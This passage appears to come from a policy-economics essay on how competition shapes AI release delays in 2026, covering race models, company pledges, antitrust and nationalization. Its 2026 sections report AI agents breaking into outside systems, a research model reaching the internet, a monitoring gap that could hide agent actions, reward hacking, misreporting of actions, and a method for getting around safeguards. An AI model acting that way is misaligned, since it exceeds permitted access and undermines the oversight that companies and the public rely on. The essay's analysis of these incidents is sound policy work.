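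Competition can instead delay releases when the two systems are very similar and testing is poor. Suppose there is a 15% chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe systems. The first firm to release keeps 55% of the market, but its release lets the follower learn whether its own system is safe. On average, the first firm loses $0.3 billion and the follower earns $3.8 billion. If both wait and rely on testing, each earns $1.3 billion, so neither wants to go first. Together they would earn $3.5 billion if one released immediately, compared with $2.6 billion if both waited.

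This delay is too long only if the goal is to maximize the firms' combined profits. If the public's benefits equaled the firms' profits and an unsafe release did more than about $200 billion of damage in total, it would also be best for society if both firms waited. Competition would then produce the right delay, even though each firm would be acting in its own interest.

Several assumptions decide whether firms rush or wait:

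- A larger advantage from being first makes a race more likely.
- Similar systems strengthen whichever problem the market already has. Both firms are more likely to have safe products and to fight over customers, but each also learns more by watching the other.
- Better testing makes it less useful to watch a rival, although its effect on how often firms race is mixed.
- A higher chance of a flaw moves the market from racing to waiting for a rival, and eventually to a point where nobody would release early even without competition.

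Choi and colleagues also assume that a release reveals any flaw and that the firm can then withdraw the product without further harm. This seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a model that hides its aims or one that thieves have already copied. If customers' experience doesn't reveal a flaw, a company learns little by letting a rival go first and has less reason to wait.

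### How much is being first worth?

The evidence is mixed on whether releasing first gives a company a lasting advantage. Business customers switch suppliers readily, as Ramp's records showed, so a company that releases second can win them back, and the lasting advantage of being first in that market may be small. It could grow, though, because an AI agent that has learned someone's habits is harder to replace than a chatbot.

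Choi and colleagues list two other sources of advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users, though other economists think this effect weakens once a model has learned most of what it can from the data. A company with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster.

A company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing the model. Competition may therefore push hardest on training and internal use, where customers and courts have the least influence. The direct pressure to release comes from customers and from any user data that a company can collect only by releasing.

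Liability doesn't remove that pressure either. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, the right level of liability makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by releasing first. They therefore also suggest reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open models that make it easier to switch away from a market leader. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for regulating release directly.

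### Can competition reward safety?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a more hopeful account. It argues that companies have ordinary commercial reasons to develop AI responsibly, because customers prefer safe products, injured people can sue and regulators can punish carelessness. If those incentives work, a company that cuts corners loses money, and competition favors careful companies.

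They attach conditions: customers must be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the law must make the company pay for the harm it causes, and regulators must have enough knowledge and power to act. Where these conditions fail, each company may gain by being careless, even though companies may be better off if all of them are careful. Cooperation is then easier if companies trust one another, share the benefits, gain little by cheating, lose little when another company cheats, and all suffer if things go wrong.

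The conditions mostly hold for an outage or a program that doesn't run, because the customer notices and can leave, but they mostly don't hold for deception that customers can't see or for damage that exceeds the company's worth. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are therefore probably right about everyday reliability, while the race models are a better guide to the worst risks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Recruitment is one way this might work. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for recruits therefore gives rivals a reason to copy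 a safety practice even if customers never notice it.

thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages others to build more powerful AI by staying at the front. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place. The example also has to be good enough, and he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the danger. Rivals could copy all of them and the industry would still be moving too fast.

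### What companies have put in writing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A policy of pausing only with a large enough lead resembles a race in which every team's skill is public and the leader's care depends on the size of its lead. The policy makes sense for a company that believes a less careful rival would take its place. But frontier developers are usually close together, so a company will seldom have the lead it needs to pause.

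The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for such a clause is that q in the decision rule falls once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. The argument against it is that the least careful company can lower the standard for everybody, even if each of the others relaxes its rules only slightly. Both clauses also weaken the commitment that, in the Chicago research, could slow a race, because a competitor has less reason to slow down for a company that has promised to be careful only while it is ahead or only while others are careful too.

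Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. According to thezvi, the company also made clear that it would accept outside evaluators on its own, but that most other steps to slow the frontier had to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, the business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. A prospectus has to disclose risks, so it may make competition sound more decisive than managers believe it is. Five weeks later, the company announced that it was unilaterally delaying a training run.

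### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that would make one possible later.

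Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the three steps he proposed. AI companies would give outside evaluators a place inside the company, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

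His rivals answered quickly. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plans. This suggests that a public call for restraint needn't change a company's release dates, even when its own leaders support the call. It doesn't show that competition hurried Google, which may have scheduled the launches long before.

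On November 30, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that voluntary restraint was not enough because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI reports that his proposal would also let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that carried an unacceptable risk.

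Part of the plan would slow development by barring a company from using its new model to build a successor during the 60 to 90 days, but that rule alone wouldn't stop the company from selling the model to the public. No company would fall behind by observing the wait if it applied to everyone, but one that adopts it voluntarily can. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

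On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis supported a British proposal for a global pact under which people must always control AI. So the companies agreed that there should be limits but not on what to limit, and Amodei's essay left an agency to set the capability thresholds.

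David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies wanted rules that would protect them from smaller ones. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. A $50 million bill would be 0.1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million a year. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which answers much of this objection if lawmakers set the threshold high enough. The law would still burden a new company trying to reach the frontier.

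A rule that helps the incumbents can still make the race safer, so the companies' self-interest isn't enough to judge it by. But in early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

The companies could in principle sign a contract to delay their models together, but in the United States the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to release a model later, but if several agree to do so, their customers have to wait for better products and can't turn to a competitor.

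Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output. For other joint projects, such as common technical standards, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. AI companies would probably find a shared test for dangerous capabilities easier to defend than a shared release date.

Companies that agree to delay releases may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

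On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, the lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit claims that this may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Loupia's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reported that some American competition lawyers also feared that a collective slowdown could be unlawful.

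The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. An essay followed by public support is weaker evidence than a signed contract, although a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do. Harm may be even harder to prove. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT, identifies harm as the weakest part of the case because the alleged pact was so recent. Google's autumn releases also make it harder to argue that the companies stopped competing.

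Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. A company that loses can owe three times the damage, so its lawyers may advise it not to discuss release dates with competitors at all. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were offering guidance on the subject in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be risky, since companies that meet to discuss a safe pace could also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. A narrower exemption could cover only particular safety measures and require a government official to attend the meetings.

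A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with one another. It would also remove most of the risk of losing customers to American rivals. Foreign developers could continue, although ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. Until Congress passes such a law, slowing down separately is safest for each company under antitrust law, but it is also when a company has the most to lose by waiting.

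## What did companies do in 2026 when safety and sales conflicted?

Frontier developers delayed or restricted something at least eleven times in 2026. For each case, the table lists what the company held back, who decided, what pressure is on record, how long the delay or restriction lasted, and what stayed on sale. Most of this information comes from the companies' own announcements, so the pressures listed are largely the ones they chose to mention.

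| Case | Delay or limit | Who decided | Pressure on record | How long | On sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No general release | Anthropic | Risk of helping attackers | 63 days until a comparable model went on general release | Other Claude models |
| Anthropic's spring freeze | Changes to training tasks; most new product features | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks; weak security | About a month for training tasks; until early summer for most teams | All existing models |
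| Claude Fable 5, June | All customer access | Commerce Department | Export controls | 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 and older models |
| GPT-5.6, June | Public launch | OpenAI, at the government's request | National security concerns | A few weeks at most | Older GPT models |
| OpenAI's August pause | Training of models meant for release | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | All existing products |
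| GPT-6 Astra, September | Parts of its release; advanced hacking features | OpenAI | Astra's hacking ability | Several weeks; the limit on hacking features continued after launch | GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Hacking tests; riskier training | Anthropic | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | All existing models |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its best models | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | GPT-6 Astra and other products |
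| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Never released; successor on November 17 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Meta's Muse model | Release | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's November delay | General release of new advanced models; next training run | Anthropic | Need for more safety work | At least six weeks for training | Fable 5.2 and other models |

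### Two months without Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer its model Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, no major developer had delayed a language model for fear of its effects on society since 2019, when OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2. OpenAI was worried about misinformation, a concern that turned out to be overblown.

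Withholding Mythos also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention. Banks and regulators were still discussing the decision more than a week later, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the decision served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing outside experts from checking the company's claims. She noted that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate. Another specialist quoted in the article considered the claims substantial, which could be true even if withholding the model was also good publicity.

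Anthropic probably gave up less revenue by withholding Mythos from general release than the decision suggests. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though Mythos was generally available for only a few days of it. Chips were already short that spring, so the company would have had trouble serving a large new model to everyone anyway.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically routes risky requests, including some about hacking and biology, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work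 would also go to the weaker model. In October, Anthropic opened its advanced hacking features to more security professionals, with three levels of access.

### Who switched off Fable 5?

Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer three days after the model went on sale because of a government order. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which require a license before a company can supply sensitive technology to foreigners. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off American customers too, although the order didn't apply to them.

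The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of its kind. An administration official told Mills that Washington had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and imposed the controls after failing to persuade it. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems. If this account is accurate, Anthropic chose to keep selling the model until it was legally required to stop, but the source is an anonymous official on one side of the dispute.

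The US government issued its directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could do the same. It warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

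If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, so the suspension made almost nobody safer and q in the decision rule was close to zero. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and the government hadn't published its evidence. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center later agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

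The department lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it interrupts harmless coding work more often.

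A month without an important new model would cost Anthropic $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, according to the earlier rough estimate from its prospectus, so nineteen days would cost about $250 million to $950 million. The loss was probably near the lower end, since many customers could use Opus 4.8 instead and Anthropic had plenty of work for its chips.

OpenAI accepted a similar request from the government and limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, though Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By then OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. GPT-5.6 reached the public a little under two months before Astra's launch on September 3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. That puts its release in early July, so the limit didn't last long.

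### The Hugging Face break-in and the August pause

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

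OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and Astra's growing ability as reasons. On August 7, the company had already said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

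OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune (2026). Even $15 million is less than half a percent of what OpenAI earns in a month. Fortune also reported that work on customer-facing products continued. The delay to research may have cost far more, but customers could still buy everything they could before.

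OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 and began selling Astra 16 days later, on September 3. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Selected organizations got access first, and most paying customers got it over the following days. People on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. That limit also reserved an expensive model for the customers who pay most, so safety may not have been the reason for it. Safety is a more likely reason for the limit on advanced hacking features, because security firms would have paid for them.

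The restrictions did not stop OpenAI from selling Astra, a model with the company's highest risk rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the safeguards worked. In a test OpenAI designed after the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

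OpenAI ran those tests itself and credits the improvement to several long-running research projects. The results suggest Astra was safer than Sol in these respects, but they don't show how much of the difference came from a few extra weeks.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company then had teams of agents attack its defenses. The agents found routes to the live internet, and OpenAI says it closed those routes. It resumed work on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to OpenAI as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

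Outsiders learned this only on October 23, three weeks after the pause ended. A day earlier, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had therefore decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough.

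### The Astra model that customers never got

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to its instructions and how it reported its actions to users. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation as the shelved one.

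A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The previous gap, between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, was slightly under two months, so shelving a flagship model had delayed OpenAI's next major release by roughly two or three weeks. OpenAI again rated the new model critical for hacking, and it was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

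OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had beaten that model on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a widely used overall index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a 20% cut in Astra's standard prices.

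Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI little for a company of its size. If the model had added 10% to annualized revenue of $50 billion, it would have brought in about $420 million a month. An October launch would have put it on sale 17 to 47 days before its successor, so on that assumption OpenAI gave up between about $240 million and $650 million. A 1% fall in a $1.25 trillion valuation would cost its owners $12.5 billion. If releasing the model would have raised the chance of such a fall by more than about 5 percentage points, shelving it made financial sense even at the higher cost, though OpenAI may well have had better motives.

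### What Anthropic stopped before and after the break-ins

Anthropic's most expensive precautions that spring may have been ones few outsiders noticed. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training rewards by cheating. Anthropic was also making new training tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze changes to those tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

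At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes all of this. The company published the post on August 31, after the break-ins, when it had strong reason to show that it had been careful, but the work had begun months earlier.

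Part of this effort would have pleased customers, who were complaining about outages. Better training tasks also improve the product, because a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat on a customer's work. Safety conflicted with sales over the features that Anthropic didn't build that spring, but much of what its engineers did instead served both goals.

After discovering its own break-ins, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped riskier training on those models for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training. Every released Claude model stayed on sale throughout. Pausing a safety test doesn't necessarily make a release safer, because the company knows less about the model unless it delays the release until it has the results.

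Anthropic's announcement on November 30 went further, because it paused the general release of new advanced models as well as delaying training. The company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and listed its shares 11 days earlier, so it had a new product to sell and plenty of cash. Pausing at almost any other time would have cost it more. But the pause in releases had no announced end, and it will cost Anthropic more each time a rival launches a better model.

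Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to show that companies could restrain themselves. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down.

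### How much did they give up?

The companies gave up some sales to avoid harm. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market without being ordered to, and OpenAI abandoned a model it could have sold in October. Both companies accepted filters that annoyed paying customers. Anthropic said it needed Fable's unpopular 30-day data rule to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, and admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

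But most of the restrictions were short. Apart from the large training run, OpenAI's pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and both began after its models had done something it hadn't authorized. No company chose to withdraw a product already on general sale. The government caused the only such withdrawal, that of Fable 5.

The companies were most willing to delay research, new features and models that customers had never used. This fits the decision rule, because s is large when a company withdraws an existing model. Customers who have built a business on that model would suffer at once and might never return. Few customers will leave because a model they have never tried is three weeks late.

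A short pause can still be worthwhile, because fixing a particular security flaw may take only days. A company that acts after an incident wasn't necessarily careless about everything else, since the incident may have revealed a danger it had underestimated. The evidence from 2026 suggests that commercial developers will accept delays of days or weeks and pay for extra safeguards, at least when an incident or their own tests have alarmed them, but it doesn't show any of them giving up a large part of its revenue for safety.

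### Caution, conviction or fear of regulation

A company that delays a model only to protect its profits should release it as soon as waiting costs more than it saves. A company that believes the model would do unacceptable harm should keep waiting after that point, even while a rival takes its customers. A company that fears regulation should become more careful when officials threaten new rules and relax when they lose interest. Any of these motives can lead to the same two-week pause, and executives may have all three at once.

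OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 is most consistent with fear of regulation, because the government had asked for it, Altman objected to it, and Anthropic had just lost access to its customers after refusing a similar request. Anthropic's behavior that month is harder to classify. It may have refused because it cared about revenue or because it sincerely believed its safeguards were good enough. In its statement, Anthropic did support giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, which a company concerned only with avoiding regulation would have little reason to do.

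OpenAI's limits on internal use, which customers never see, could reflect conviction about safety or only fear of lawsuits. An internal test had just led to a break-in at another company, and 15 states were demanding answers in August. Anthropic's spring freeze is somewhat better evidence of conviction, because it began before the public knew about any of the break-ins and drew little publicity at the time.

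GPT-6.2 Astra could help show whether safety results or commercial pressure decided the release date. If OpenAI set a standard for staying within instructions before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard, that would suggest safety results did. If OpenAI lowered the standard after Google and Anthropic moved ahead, commercial pressure would be the better explanation. Managers' estimates of lost revenue, written before they decided, would also help. Lawsuits such as California's could make such documents public.

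### Testing that nobody announces

Companies usually announce a pause, which may improve their reputation, but hardly any announce that they have cut safety testing from two months to one. Outsiders normally find out about such cuts only if an employee or a tester talks to a journalist, so a list of public decisions makes the industry look more careful than it is.

The best-known reports of shortened testing come from before 2026 and concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient and automated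 part of it.

Software can now run tests in an afternoon that once took a team a month, so faster testing isn't always worse. But some problems take time to find, however many tests a company runs at once, because people need time to think of new attacks and a model may misbehave only during long tasks.

The companies' accounts from 2026 show how checks can fall behind without anyone deciding to shorten them. Anthropic admitted that by spring, flaws in its training tasks were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. Human reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI acknowledged that before the summer it hadn't monitored all the training and internal use in which its models had access to tools. Both companies had been expanding their work faster than their ability to check it, though neither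 admission shows that a manager cut testing to meet a launch date.

Shortened testing can cancel out a safety delay. Suppose a company quietly cuts its testing of each model from eight weeks to four, then announces a two-week delay for safety. The public sees a company slowing down, but the model comes out two weeks earlier than under the old practice.

The record can also leave out cases of caution. A company that privately decides to test for another month may never mention it, especially if it had not announced a launch date. Anthropic's spring freeze went largely unnoticed until the company described it in August. The table omits both undisclosed delays and undisclosed shortcuts, and only the companies know which are more common. A company's own announcement gives the length of a pause, but seldom how much testing was originally planned. An outside evaluator with access to the original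 launch plans could compare them with what happened.

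## Which of these pressures would a nationalized program lose?

The companies that delayed models in 2026 faced pressure from customers, shareholders and courts. A nationalized program, meaning frontier AI development that a government owns or directs, would lose some of these pressures, and which ones would depend on how the government took control. A government could buy half of a company's shares and leave it selling the same products to the same customers, or move the researchers into an agency that sells nothing.

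### Four forms of government control

- An agency lab employs its researchers as government staff and gets its money from Congress, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology does.
- A contractor-run lab belongs to the government, but a company or university manages it and employs the staff. Los Alamos, which designed the first nuclear weapons, works this way.
- In a company with a large state shareholder, the government holds enough votes to influence decisions, and private investors own the rest.
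- Under soft nationalization, the company stays private while the government gradually tightens its control. Officials might vet its customers, restrict its releases, require security clearances for its staff or classify its research.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a full government takeover. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies. He counts equity stakes, export controls and dependence on government contracts as early forms of nationalization, so he thinks it has already begun.

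The soft nationalization model similarly predicts that officials will add controls with each new security worry and take over a company completely only if everything else has failed. Frontier labs would be difficult to buy or seize because they are deeply embedded in some of the world's largest companies, and a government can get much of the control it wants without ownership. The government's 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, since it owned no part of either model's developer.

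The government has been buying shares elsewhere. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that it had announced 43 deals involving stock or rights to buy it, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. According to Kalash, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Even a small stake can give the government power if it comes with special rights, like the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* describes.

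The table shows how each form would affect the four brakes and three pushes, assuming that the two kinds of government lab work mainly for the government and that the state shareholder owns half of the company.

| Pressure | Agency lab | Contractor-run lab | Company half owned by the state | Private firm under tightening control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Mostly lost | Weakened by legal defenses and government indemnities | Kept | Kept, except for some things the government orders |
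| Reputation | Weakened by secrecy | Weakened by secrecy, though the contractor wants its next contract | Kept | Kept for public products |
| Business customers | Replaced by government users who can't easily leave | Replaced by the same users | Kept | Kept, though officials may restrict who can buy |
| Investors | Replaced by annual budgets | Replaced by annual budgets and a management fee | Half kept, half replaced by a public commission | Kept |
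| Revenue | Lost | Lost, apart from the fee | Kept, perhaps strengthened | Kept |
| Spending commitments | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept |
| Rivals | Foreign rivals only, if there is a single program | Foreign rivals only, if there is a single program | Kept by the company, weaker for the state shareholder | Kept |

### Half of the shares

The most detailed proposal for a state shareholder is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, including chip suppliers, data center owners and robot makers as well as model developers. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half its equity. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another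 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

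The government would receive half of every class of share. Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, would be left with about 25%, and the Treasury would have half of all votes. The Treasury could then block a proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one alone. It would also own half of the shares that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board, and it is unclear who would choose a director if the Treasury and the trust disagreed.

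The company would still face nearly all of its commercial pressures. The U.S. Senate bill protects directors from complaints that they put the public goals ahead of profit, but it doesn't protect the company from claims by people its models injure. Customers could still leave, and suppliers could still demand payment.

Dividing ownership doesn't by itself change the decision about when to release a model. In the earlier invented example, a month of testing was worth $250 million to a company with $50 billion at stake and cost it $600 million. After the transfer, the original shareholders would have half of each amount, $125 million against $300 million, and would still want to release the model. The commission could vote differently because public safety is one of its goals, so it can count harm to people outside the company.

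The fund would also have a financial reason to care less about rivals. Suppose it owns half of each of two competing developers, and a month's delay sends customers worth $200 million from one to the other. The fund loses $100 million on the first and gains about as much on the second, so waiting costs it only half of the $400 million in forgone profit, or $200 million. The delaying company's private shareholders bear half of both losses, or $300 million. If an incident would cost the company $100 billion, the month of testing is worth $250 million to the fund and the same to the private shareholders, so the fund would gain by waiting but the private shareholders would do better by releasing.

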